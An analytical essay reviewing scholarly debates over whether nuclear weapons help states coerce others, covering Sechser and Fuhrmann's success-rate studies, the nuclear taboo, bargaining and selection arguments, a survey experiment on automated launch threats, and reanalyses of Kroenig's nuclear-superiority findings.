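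It is less clear that accidents like these would lead to nuclear war. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes that Schelling's strategy assumes inadvertent war is a strong possibility, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg has warned strategists against building on such abstractions. The political scientist Robert Powell also objected that someone still has to decide whether to launch after an accident. In his view, if leaders are rational and in control of their weapons, they will decide not to, so the accident would not lead to nuclear war.

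Pauly and McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, answer that leaders are not reliably rational. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control when humiliated, or mistake an act by the other side's subordinates for a deliberate provocation. The opponent cannot predict how a particular person will respond, and that uncertainty is itself a source of leverage. On this view, the danger arises because a human being still makes the choice. This seems to describe a crisis better than an account in which war simply breaks out. It also makes the risk harder for a challenger to adjust, since a leader can order an alert but can hardly plan to lose self-control.

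Leaders seldom deliberately raise the risk of nuclear war, and Sechser and Fuhrmann think leaders avoid it because they prefer to keep control. Raising the risk also endangers a leader's own country over something it could usually live without. Many officials, especially in the United States, have been reluctant even to mention nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann know of no senior American official who suggested, when President Clinton threatened Serbia over Kosovo, that a refusal might lead to nuclear use. Their case studies also show that opponents often miss or misread nuclear signals, so a leader may run the risk for no benefit. Reiter adds that a nuclear threat could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

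There are exceptions. Reiter notes that Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves allow that brinkmanship may have contributed to the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, and that Israeli brinkmanship may have contributed to the American decision to resupply Israel during the 1973 war. In the second case, Israel would have been coercing a friendly state, which is unusual.

### Taboo or tradition

Much of the skeptics' case rests on the expected backlash against nuclear use. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who wrote a history of American restraint with nuclear weapons, argued in the discussion with Trager and colleagues that the explanation in Sechser and Fuhrmann's book depends mostly on the severe consequences a state would face for using nuclear weapons. A state would face them, she said, largely because governments and publics regard nuclear use as illegitimate. She called the book "closet constructivism",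 after the school of thought that explains what states do by their shared norms.

Tannenwald's term is the nuclear taboo, which she defined in 1999 as "a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons", one that carries an expectation of awful consequences for whoever breaks it. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use", which implies a weaker constraint. He argues that leaders have held back chiefly because using nuclear weapons would harm their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. On this account, they are protecting an interest and could decide differently if it changed.

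The taboo and reputation accounts predict the same behaviour most of the time. Either could explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. Their predictions differ when nuclear use would bring a large military benefit. A leader who respects a taboo should rule it out anyway, while one who follows a tradition should weigh the benefit against the damage to the country's reputation. Threats by a desperate state are therefore more believable if Paul is right that non-use is a tradition.

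Surveys suggest that the American public, at least, does not treat the use of nuclear weapons as a strict taboo. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2013 that Americans were much more willing to support a nuclear strike on a terrorist target when told it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. In a 2017 survey by Sagan and Valentino about an imaginary war with Iran, a clear majority of American respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would save 20,000 American soldiers but kill two million Iranian civilians.

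These answers fit Paul's account better than Tannenwald's, but they come from members of the public rather than the leaders who would order a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz call the strength of the norm "highly debatable" and note that other studies have found relatively large gaps between the public and elites on nuclear questions. Presidents and ministers may well feel more bound by the norm than survey respondents do, if only because they would have to face the allies and rivals whose reaction they fear. Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument doesn't require the norm to be absolute, but they acknowledge that nuclear weapons could become more useful for coercion if it disappeared.

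### Handing the decision to a machine

If a nuclear threat is hard to believe because a person would have to carry it out, a state might try to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union partly did this during the Cold War with a system known as Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

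Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more credible. They asked respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. All respondents first read a version in which President Putin does not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which he threatens to launch at least one at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. In some versions of the nuclear threat Putin keeps control of the launch, while in others an artificial intelligence system launches automatically when Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in 2023, on about 1,060 more in 2024 with milder wording, and on 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024.

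Explicit threats were more credible than the vague warning in every sample. In the first public sample, they raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line from 35 to 56 percent, and lowered support for crossing it from 54 to 45 percent. But explicit threats also made respondents see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher defence spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. A challenger that makes such threats may therefore face a better-armed opponent later.

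In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, compared with a threat that left the decision to Putin, and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. The automated threat remained more credible in the second sample, where the text no longer said that a computer would make the final decision, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

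Members of parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the threat with Putin in control and 39 percent after the automated one. The last two figures are not significantly different, and the legislators did not think automation made accidents significantly more likely. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when no one could reason with the other side, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

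The result is better evidence about holding territory than about winning it by threats. In the scenario, Russia has already invaded and NATO can comply by doing nothing, so the threat is deterrent in the sense used here. Schwartz and Horowitz consider this classification partly subjective, because complying would mean NATO abandoning its promise to defend Estonia. They also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government could not be so certain, and doubt about whether the system was on would weaken the threat.

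The legislators' answers also complicate the skeptics' explanation. The legislators thought there was nearly a 40 percent chance that Russia would carry out an explicit threat, far above the 9 percent at which B gives up its valley, but on average they still leaned towards defending Estonia. Answering a survey is not dangerous, so some of them might have chosen differently in a real crisis. But if the answers are sincere, a target can find a nuclear threat quite believable and still refuse, because it has made a promise to an ally or fears what the challenger will demand next.

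## What success rates can and cannot prove

Sechser and Fuhrmann's case against the coercionists rests largely on the success rates of threats. But governments choose how much to demand, whom to threaten and which disputes to risk. If nuclear weapons affect those choices, a state could gain a great deal from them without its threats succeeding more often.

### Stronger states can ask for more

The political scientist Phil Arena made this point on Duck of Minerva with an invented example. Two challengers each want a territory that someone else holds. The strong one would end a war holding 80 percent of it, and the weak one 20 percent. War would also do the defender other harm, which Arena measures in territory. Half of all defenders would find that harm as bad as losing another 10 percent, and the other half, who are more resolved, as bad as losing another 1 percent. Neither challenger knows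 which kind of defender it faces.

A defender accepts a demand if doing so leaves it at least as well off as fighting would. All defenders therefore accept a demand for 81 percent from the strong challenger, only the less resolved half accept 90 percent, and none accept more. For the weak challenger, the corresponding limits are 21 and 30 percent.

Each challenger can make the safe demand or the ambitious one. If the strong state demands 90 percent of the territory, it gets that half the time and otherwise fights a war that wins it 80 percent on average. Its overall average is 85 percent, before subtracting its losses from fighting. The weak state's average, calculated the same way, is 25 percent. Both states do better with the ambitious demand as long as their losses in a war would be worth less than 8 percent of the territory.

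| Challenger | Share it would win in a war | Demand every defender accepts | Demand half of defenders accept | Average share from the ambitious demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 81% | 90% | 85% |
| Weak | 20% | 21% | 30% | 25% |

Both states succeed half the time, but the strong one ends up with more than three times as much. Arena notes that a larger sample would not help. With 500 crises of each kind, a researcher would have systematic evidence that strong states' threats succeed no more often, but would still be wrong to conclude that strength gives no bargaining advantage.

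In this example, the success rate depends on how much risk of war the challenger will accept. A state that would lose more than 8 percent in a war asks for the safe amount and succeeds every time, however weak it is. Arena suggests that American threats may often fail because the United States is wealthy and secure enough to make demands it knows its adversaries may reject.

The example gives the coercionists limited support, because Arena's strong state is strong in its ability to seize more territory, which skeptics say nuclear weapons cannot help with. Suppose instead that the weak challenger acquires a weapon that makes war worse for every defender by the equivalent of another 20 percent of the territory. It can now demand 41 percent and be sure of getting it. A demand for 50 percent would succeed half the time, but a refusal would lead to a war that would win it only 20 percent on average,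 so it does better to take the 41. Its success rate rises from 50 to 100 percent, the kind of improvement that Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for and did not find.

But if only the less resolved defenders believe in the added danger, the challenger's best demand is 50 percent, provided that a war would cost it less than 28. It then succeeds half the time, as before, but its average share rises from 25 to 35 percent. Equal success rates are therefore compatible with some kinds of nuclear advantage but not others.

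Arena's argument relies on the challenger being unsure how resolved its opponent is. This assumption is common; *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, for example, likens coercers to poker players who see only their own cards. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley raised the same objection as Arena in the discussion with Trager and colleagues, arguing that states raise their demands when their bargaining position improves, and that this should change the benchmark for success. Arena criticized Kroenig as well as Sechser and Fuhrmann, because both sides had counted wins and losses without measuring what the states had demanded.

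Success rates are the right evidence for an official who wants to know whether an ultimatum is likely to work, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a nuclear state gets more from other states than it would have without the bomb.

### Governments know about the bomb before a crisis starts

A second difficulty is that governments usually know who has nuclear weapons before they get into a dispute. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) showed how such knowledge can distort the record, using a disagreement among researchers about threats to defend a third country from attack. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 crises with such threats and judged 34 of the threats successful. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases as genuine and found at most two successes. Both pairs thought they disagreed about how to read the history, but Fearon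 thought governments' choices about which crises to enter could account for much of the gap.

In his account, a leader who makes a threat and then backs down is punished for it, mainly by criticism at home. A government that expects resistance will therefore start a crisis only if it cares a great deal about the issue, while one that expects little resistance may start one over a mild interest. Believable warnings thus tend to go to determined opponents who have already taken them into account, while doubtful ones tend to go to opportunists who may give up easily. Lebow and Stein had dropped the cases in which the threats did not seem serious, so determined opponents made up a larger share of the cases they kept.

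Fearon illustrates this with two German decisions. In the 1903 dispute over Venezuela's debts, Germany used gunships because its diplomats had asked in Washington and expected no American resistance. When the United States massed its navy in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, although it is doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia. He supported Austria anyway, and Russia's military preparations, which German leaders took very seriously, did not stop him.

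These cases fit the theory, but Fearon chose them to illustrate it. The estimate of Bethmann's beliefs also comes largely from his assistant's record of one conversation. Lebow and Stein explained failed warnings differently, arguing that strongly motivated leaders ignore or misread them. Fearon's basic point does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that governments consider what they already know about an opponent before they provoke it.

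Suppose 100 governments are each considering an action that a certain state would want to reverse, such as seizing one of its ships. If that state has no nuclear weapons, 60 go ahead, and 30 of them yield when it threatens them. If it has nuclear weapons, most of the less committed governments hold back, so only 20 go ahead, and five of them yield. The success rate of its threats falls from 50 to 25 percent, but the state faces 40 fewer provocations. Fearon says that a more believable threat should still work better in any single crisis, and that credibility does not cause failure.

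Downes and Glaser apply this reasoning to nuclear threats. They argue that states that stay in a crisis as it escalates tend to be evenly matched in commitment and capability, so the nuclear balance no longer predicts which side will back down. The outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis, unless the target could not have anticipated the nuclear threat.

The selection argument helps the coercionists less than it might seem. The 40 governments that held back were deterred, and the skeptics have always accepted that nuclear weapons deter. Selection can explain why a nuclear state's compellent threats often fail, but that is not evidence that the bomb makes other states give things up. The argument is also compatible with almost any success rate, so the low rate for nuclear states is not evidence for it.

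### Sechser and Fuhrmann's checks

Sechser and Fuhrmann considered that nuclear states might fail more often because they pick harder fights. In *Standoffs* they say a definitive test would require giving nuclear weapons to some challengers at random. Since no one can run that experiment, they tried three substitutes.

They first compared what the two groups demanded, classing demands about territory or leadership as high-stakes and demands about policy or ideology as low-stakes. High-stakes demands made up 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands and 72 percent of non-nuclear challengers' demands. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that nuclear states fail because they are more likely to ask for land or a change of government.

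This comparison does not show how large the demands were. In Arena's example, both challengers want territory, so demands for 90 percent and 30 percent of it would both count as high-stakes. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore claimed more than the comparison can support when they later told Beardsley that nuclear powers generally do not make larger demands.

The categories can also mislead. The 2001 demand that Afghanistan hand over al Qaeda's leaders concerned neither Afghan territory nor the country's leadership, but the Taliban lost power after refusing it. A low-stakes demand is also not necessarily easier to win. If the issue matters little to the challenger too, the target has less reason to believe the threat, as Sechser and Fuhrmann's own theory implies.

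They then looked at high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either. This comparison is fairer, but it splits a small sample in two. If 51 percent of the 49 nuclear threats were high-stakes, there were about 25 of them. If five of those 25 had succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from 9 to 39 percent. A sample of this size can rule out that nuclear threats usually work in one kind of crisis, but it can't rule out a moderate advantage.

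The third check was a statistical model that jointly estimates how likely a state is to make a threat and how likely the threat is to succeed. Some pairs of states may be so hostile that they are more likely to make threats and less likely to compromise. If nuclear states have more such enemies, a study of threats alone could wrongly attribute the failures to their weapons. A joint model can correct for part of this bias. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were neither more likely to make threats nor more likely to succeed with them.

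They also say that the model addresses the possibility that nuclear states coerce others without making threats. This seems too strong, because the threat data contain no entry either when B quietly gives A what it wants or when A wants nothing. A model can estimate how many threats to expect between two states, but it cannot show what the target did to avoid one.

In their reply to Beardsley, Sechser and Fuhrmann mention a fourth check that comes closer to answering this objection. They examined disputes that were already under way when one side acquired nuclear weapons. Because these disputes were already on record, any later concession by the other side should be visible. The test also compares a state with its earlier self, not with other countries. But building a bomb takes years and rivals often know about the programme, so they may adjust before the weapon exists. Few states have ever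 acquired nuclear weapons, which also limits the number of such disputes.

Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that none of these checks removes every barrier to causal inference, but they argue that together the checks weaken the alternative explanations. That argument is fair for one alternative, that nuclear states choose harder issues. But none of the checks measures how much the challenger demanded compared with what it could have won by fighting.

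### The kind of state that builds a bomb

Beardsley also pointed out that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and that this choice may be related to how well they do at coercion. If states that have struggled to get their way, or that have unusual ambitions, are more likely to build the bomb, they might have a poor record even if they would have done worse without it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a novel suggestion that deserves more research, but they doubt that it fits the history. They agree that China's failure to take Taiwan in the 1950s and North Korea's failure to unite the peninsula might have contributed to those countries' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. But they think the main motive in both cases was fear of nuclear blackmail, and that Mao Zedong began China's programme mostly because of American threats. They also note that China did not begin a coercive campaign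 after its first test in 1964, and that the British, French, Israeli, South African and Indian programmes do not look like responses to failed coercion either.

This is a reasonable answer to the idea that states build the bomb because they are bad at making threats. But states that build it out of fear are also unusual, because their enemies are likely to be hostile, committed and hard to coerce. Their threats may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to their weapons.

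The average success rate for nuclear challengers in *Standoffs* depends heavily on which states are counted. The United States made 17 of the 51 listed threats by nuclear challengers, and six succeeded, or 35 percent, slightly above the rate for non-nuclear challengers. All other nuclear states together succeeded in four of 34, or 12 percent. With so few cases, chance may account for some of this gap, but possession of the bomb cannot, since all these states had it. The 20 percent average combines a superpower with worldwide interests and states such as Israel and South Africa, whose listed threats were all aimed at countries in their own regions.

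### Concessions without a threat

A list of threats will leave out the bomb's greatest successes if targets give way before anyone threatens them. Anderson, Debs and Monteiro (2019) argue in *General Nuclear Compellence* that this happens. The term refers to a new nuclear state's ability to obtain favourable behaviour from allies and adversaries outside crises simply because it has the weapons, whether or not it intends to pressure anyone.

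The proposed mechanism is fear of escalation. Once a state has nuclear weapons, any conflict involving it could become nuclear. Its adversaries may offer concessions to keep relations calm. Its allies may promise more protection so that it never needs to use the weapons, or may distance themselves to avoid being dragged into a nuclear war. The effect should be largest for a state with weaker conventional forces than its adversaries and little protection from allies, because such a state is the most likely to need its nuclear weapons.

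The theory usefully predicts that the United States should be one of the worst places to look for nuclear leverage. But the evidence for the theory is thin. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with France, China, Israel and South Africa. France had strong American protection when it tested its first bomb in 1960, so they expected the bomb to help France gain independence from Washington more than concessions from Moscow. France did later withdraw its forces from NATO's military structure, expel American troops and improve relations with the Soviet Union.

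These events are consistent with the theory, but President Charles de Gaulle already wanted a more independent France before he had a bomb. Anderson and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union also had a motive unrelated to fear of French weapons, because encouraging France to drift away from the United States would divide the Western alliance. They acknowledge that many other factors may have shaped all four cases, and claim only that the record is consistent with their argument.

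Downes and Glaser object that in three of the four cases the concessions came from allies, not adversaries. The exception is American recognition of the People's Republic of China and the downgrading of relations with Taiwan. They note that Washington had other reasons, including its wish to isolate the Soviet Union. The timing also gives the nuclear explanation little support, since full recognition came only in 1979, more than 14 years after China's first test.

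Downes and Glaser also doubt that adversaries often concede in advance. If the nuclear state respects the taboo on using its weapons, others will expect a nuclear threat only over something very important. A concession that large would be easy to see, and they know of none. A target also has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still concede if it does. This reasoning is persuasive if the target fears a deliberate ultimatum, but less so if it fears, as Anderson and colleagues suppose, that an ordinary conflict might escalate out of control, because it would then want to avoid the conflict altogether.

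Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tested a broader version of the idea. Their premise, close to Arena's, is that a state that becomes stronger should receive better terms without necessarily fighting more or less often, because states make their own bargains. States in tense relationships are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which makes the weapons look more closely connected to conflict than they are, a problem Beardsley later raised. They therefore used a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of the weapons from the reasons for building them. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but had little effect on whether it fought.

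The measure of status was whether other states gave the country diplomatic recognition. A 2020 check by Fox and colleagues, using the original data and code, reproduced the result exactly, according to FORRT's *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, an entry in a public register of replications. The estimated effect was 0.168, with a standard error of 0.033. An estimate five times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, but rerunning the same code does not test whether the method was sound.

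This is some of the best evidence that nuclear states gain something that success rates don't capture, but the gain may be small, since opening an embassy in a country is a smaller concession than giving up territory to it. Governments also had many reasons to recognise the United States, the Soviet Union or China, and it is hard to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of great-power status statistically when the two so often go together. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of some 1,500 rounds of negotiation is more direct evidence about territory, and it found that nuclear states won concessions no more often than others.

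### What evidence would settle the question

The historian Francis Gavin is a prominent critic of the statistical approach. Downes and Glaser cite his point that most cases in the leading data sets contain no nuclear threat, and his criticism of how Sechser and Fuhrmann measured stakes. In *A History of Things That Didn't Happen*, Gavin (2021) describes the history of nuclear weapons as largely a history of events that did not occur. Wars that no one started and demands that no one made cannot be counted. *Must We Mean What We Say*, a War on the Rocks essay on American nuclear policy, calls credibility and resolve "almost impossible to observe or measure".

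Instead of comparing success rates, researchers can look at how a state's foreign policy changed after it acquired the bomb. The political scientist Mark Bell did this for Britain, South Africa and the United States, with shorter studies of five other countries. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of his book and another by Gavin, describes the result as a typology of the behaviours that nuclear weapons make easier. Comparing the same state before and after avoids some of the problems of comparing states as different as Israel and Belgium. But other things change at the same time. Britain, for example, was losing an empire in the years after its first test.

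Arena would prefer a test that ignores threats and relates changes in states' conventional and nuclear forces to shifts in how the benefits they compete for, such as territory and influence, are divided among them. But he says no one has a good measure of that division, and he suspects the question cannot be answered.

A more modest data set could still narrow the disagreement. For each dispute, it would record what the challenger demanded, what it could probably have won by fighting and what actually changed hands, and it would include disputes in which no one made a threat. Estimating the outcome of a war that never happened would require judgment, but military staffs often made such estimates at the time. Government archives could help explain concessions made without a threat. In China's case, researchers would look for evidence of whether American officials, when they decided to downgrade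 relations with Taiwan, had considered how much more dangerous it had become to defend the island against a nuclear-armed China.

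## Does having more warheads win crises?

The skeptics' main evidence comes from counting threats. Coercionists have mostly counted crises, using the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, which list the states involved in each crisis and how it ended for them. A state can be in a crisis without having threatened anyone, so these data also include states that only wanted to keep what they had.

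### Nuclear states against non-nuclear states

*Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) examines crises from 1945 to 2000. It starts from the idea that a state gets a better deal, and gets it sooner, if its opponent expects the crisis to be costly. Nuclear weapons both raise and lower this expected cost, because they make all-out war worse but also less likely.

Suppose an all-out war would cost the opponent 100 and has a 20 percent chance of happening, for an expected cost of 20. If nuclear weapons raise the damage to 1,000 and lower the chance of war to 5 percent, the expected cost rises to 50. If they lower the chance to 1 percent instead, the expected cost falls to 10. Theory alone cannot show which case is more realistic, so Beardsley and Asal examined the historical record.

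Nuclear states facing a non-nuclear opponent were more likely to prevail, and their crises were substantially shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. They were also more likely to prevail than states in crises between two nuclear states. Beardsley and Asal, as quoted in Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs*, concluded that owning nuclear weapons helps states succeed "even when they do not 'use' these weapons".

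This is the coercionists' best evidence about nuclear monopoly, and it conflicts with the MCT results, in which challengers with a monopoly did worse than others. The shorter crises are also consistent with opponents of nuclear states giving way sooner. But a state counts as prevailing if it gains concessions or if its opponent drops its own demands, so a nuclear state that merely resisted a demand counts the same as one that won something new. Nuclear states also tend to have strong armies, which can end a crisis quickly without nuclear weapons.

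### Kroenig's model of resolve

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, makes the bolder claim that a larger arsenal helps even when both sides could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. He builds on Schelling's idea of brinkmanship and tries to work out how much risk of nuclear war each side will bear.

In a simple version of the model, a state can give in or hold out. Giving in is worth s. If the state holds out, there is a chance p of nuclear disaster, which is worth d, and otherwise the other side gives in and the state gets w. Holding out is therefore worth (1 − p) × w + p × d, and the state prefers it as long as this is greater than s. Solving for p gives the greatest risk the state will accept, which is its resolve:

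R = (w − s) / (w − d)

The top of the fraction is what the state has at stake, or how much better winning would be than giving in. The bottom is how much worse disaster would be than winning. A state will run more risk if it cares more about the dispute, and less if it would suffer more in a nuclear war.

Kroenig adds a link between d and the nuclear balance. A state with the larger arsenal can do more damage to its opponent and destroy more of the weapons that would otherwise hit its own territory, so it should expect to suffer less than its opponent would.

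Suppose winning is worth 10 and giving in is worth −10 to both states, but nuclear war is worth −90 to the superior state and −190 to the inferior one. The superior state will accept a risk of war of up to 20/100, or 20 percent, and the inferior state only up to 20/200, or 10 percent. Once the risk passes 10 percent, the inferior state gives in. The superior state can therefore win the crisis even if a war would harm it and not be worth fighting, as long as it fears the war less than its opponent does.

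The stakes matter as much as the damage, though. If the dispute matters twice as much to the inferior state, so that winning is worth 20 and giving in −20, it will accept a 19 percent risk (40/210), which nearly eliminates the other side's advantage. At two and a half times the original stakes, the inferior state would accept 23 percent and win.

If nuclear war would be far worse for both, at −990 and −1,990, the limits fall to 2 percent and 1 percent. The superior state still wins in the model because it will accept twice the risk. But to use this advantage, it would have to push the risk of war above 1 percent and keep it below 2. It's hard to see how a leader could control a nuclear alert or a naval blockade that precisely.

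| Situation | Superior state's resolve | Inferior state's resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes; war worth −90 and −190 | 20% | 10% |
| Same, with the inferior state's stakes doubled | 20% | 19% |
| Equal stakes; war worth −990 and −1,990 | 2% | 1% |
| Equal stakes; war worth −1,990 to both | 1% | 1% |

### Is one catastrophe worse than another?

Kroenig's argument depends on leaders thinking that nuclear war would not be equally disastrous for both sides. Otherwise, as the last row of the table shows, having more warheads gives no advantage.

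Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, raised this objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book. Kroenig measures the damage from a nuclear attack by how many warheads a state can launch, how many cities they would devastate and how many people they would kill. Glaser thinks that after tens of detonations on major cities, further differences in damage are probably illusory. He adds that the standard damage estimates neglect fire, fallout and the probable collapse of society.

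Preble and Ruiz (2026) endorse this objection in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. They also give the opposing view of Kroenig, who argues that the expected harm from nuclear war varies meaningfully. He doubts that a war among major powers ever meant Armageddon, and he thinks it clearly doesn't today.

Both positions may be right about different arsenals. A government that expects to lose two cities might well take more risks than one that expects to lose a hundred. But it is much less plausible that a government expecting to lose a hundred cities would feel bolder because its enemy would lose a hundred and fifty.

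Preble and Ruiz also accuse Kroenig of a contradiction. He attributes the superior state's advantage to its ability to destroy enemy weapons, but he measures the harm from war in deaths, which they associate with attacks on cities. This objection is weak because a state that destroys missiles before they are launched saves its own citizens' lives, so deaths are a sensible measure of what it gains.

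A better objection, from a review by Sechser, is that if the nuclear balance determined resolve and both sides knew the balance, the inferior state would give in before a crisis began. If they did not know the balance, it could not affect their decisions. Kroenig's formula partly avoids this problem because resolve also depends on the stakes, which a rival knows less well. Two governments can therefore agree about who has more warheads and still disagree about who will back down first.

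But if the nuclear balance is known in advance and matters, inferior states should start fewer crises. Using new data on strategic nuclear forces, Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, found that having a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis. The result held for various measures of the balance. This is hard to reconcile with Kroenig's argument, because leaders would have to ignore the balance when they start a crisis and then respect it when deciding whether to back down.

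### Twenty crises between nuclear states

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. The crises range from the Korean War to the 2001 confrontation between India and Pakistan and contain 26 pairs of opposing states. Each pair appears twice, once from each side, which gives 52 observations.

The ICB researchers record one of four outcomes for each state: victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat. Kroenig counted victory as success and the other three as failure. A crisis can end with both sides achieving their goals, or with neither doing so.

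Kroenig (2013) gives the simple results in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, a reply to Sechser and Fuhrmann on the blog Duck of Minerva. Superior states achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time (about 14 of 26), and inferior states 15 percent (about four of 26). The results are similar when each crisis is counted once. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 percent.

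Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that superior states won only about half the time, which didn't seem impressive. Kroenig replied convincingly that the right comparison is with inferior states, which won much less often. The link between superiority and winning also held when he controlled for conventional military power, second-strike capability and the stakes, and when he tested for selection into crises. He found some evidence that the stakes matter too.

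In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, Kroenig claims that superior states are over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. The raw success rates, 53 percent for superior states and 15 percent for inferior ones, differ by a factor of only 3.5, so the tenfold figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the states. With so few crises, such an adjustment can greatly change the estimate.

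Kroenig says that he expected to find that superiority did not matter, and that after he found the correlation he spent several months rereading the literature before he reached an explanation that satisfied him. His initial doubts make it less likely that he went looking for this result. But he developed the theory to explain these crises, so they are a weak test of it. Crises he had not yet seen would be a stronger test, though there have been few.

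### Disputed cases

Sechser and Fuhrmann's main objection to the ICB data is that many of the crises contain no coercive threat. In their example, the Congo in 1964, the United States helped Belgian forces with a rescue mission and the Soviet Union disapproved. The researchers who compiled the ICB pairs tried to include every participant, however minor, so the data count this as a crisis between two nuclear superpowers, although neither was trying to coerce the other in any obvious way.

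Kroenig replies that the distinction between deterrence and compellence is too hard to apply. He argues that if scholars cannot agree whether the Cuban missile crisis was a case of deterrence or compellence, they should examine all serious confrontations between nuclear-armed states. This is a reasonable defence of including deterrence cases, but it doesn't explain why the Congo belongs on the list, since it was hardly a serious confrontation between Washington and Moscow.

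In a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyse Kroenig's data and propose removing the entries for the Congo, France in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and Israel in the Six Day War of 1967. France had tested a bomb by 1961, but it had no usable arsenal until 1964, and its arsenal is zero in Kroenig's own data. American intelligence reports indicate that Israel did not yet have nuclear weapons during the 1967 war, although other sources disagree.

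Higgins and colleagues would also change three outcomes. Kroenig counts the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969 as a Soviet victory, relying on Kissinger's memoirs. They call it a stalemate, partly because Chinese troops were allowed to stay on the disputed island. They count the Korean War as a Soviet victory because the United States failed to obtain North Korea's surrender and its forces had to retreat south. Both changes restore the original ICB coding. The third departs from it by treating the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as a draw. They argue that China discouraged Taiwan from declaring independence and may never have intended to invade.

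All three changes weaken Kroenig's finding. Applied to the raw figures, they would leave superior states with about 12 victories in 26 (46 percent) and inferior states with five (19 percent). That gap is still sizeable, so the disputed outcomes alone do not explain his result.

Finally, they doubt that anyone can say whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal in the crises of 1999 and 2001. Estimates ranged from almost no warheads to 90 for India, and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. A simple test of the link between superiority and victory is statistically significant only if India had the larger arsenal.

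### Recalculating the uncertainty

The bigger problem is that the 52 observations are not independent, which limits how much confidence they can support. If the United States defeats the Soviet Union in a crisis, for example, the American victory and the Soviet defeat are one piece of evidence. Kroenig grouped linked observations into clusters to account for this, but a coding error left him with 17 clusters instead of 26.

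When Higgins and colleagues corrected the mistake, the standard error on nuclear superiority grew by about 43 percent. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if superiority had no effect, rose from Kroenig's original 0.003 to 0.039. A further correction for small samples raised it to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Kroenig said that the coding problem did not affect his results. This is true only in the sense that correcting it did not by itself make them statistically insignificant. Even with the more lenient correction, removing any one of several crises, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, makes the result insignificant.

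Removing Britain and France has the same effect. Both were allies of the United States, so their own arsenals may not have reflected their real strength. Sechser and Fuhrmann had found that the result disappeared if they also credited each state with its allies' weapons. Kroenig called this unreasonable. He pointed to the Suez crisis, in which the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw, and asked why they built their own weapons if they could rely on American ones. He preferred to drop states with a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that his findings still held. Higgins and colleagues found that they did not hold once the errors were corrected.

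To test how much the disputed codings mattered, the three researchers simulated many versions of the data in which each disputed entry had a set chance of taking their coding instead of Kroenig's. A chance of about 5 percent was enough to make the superiority effect insignificant even at the lenient 10 percent level. But the result was already close to that level before they changed any codings, so the simulation is better evidence that the finding was weak to begin with than that Kroenig's codings were wrong.

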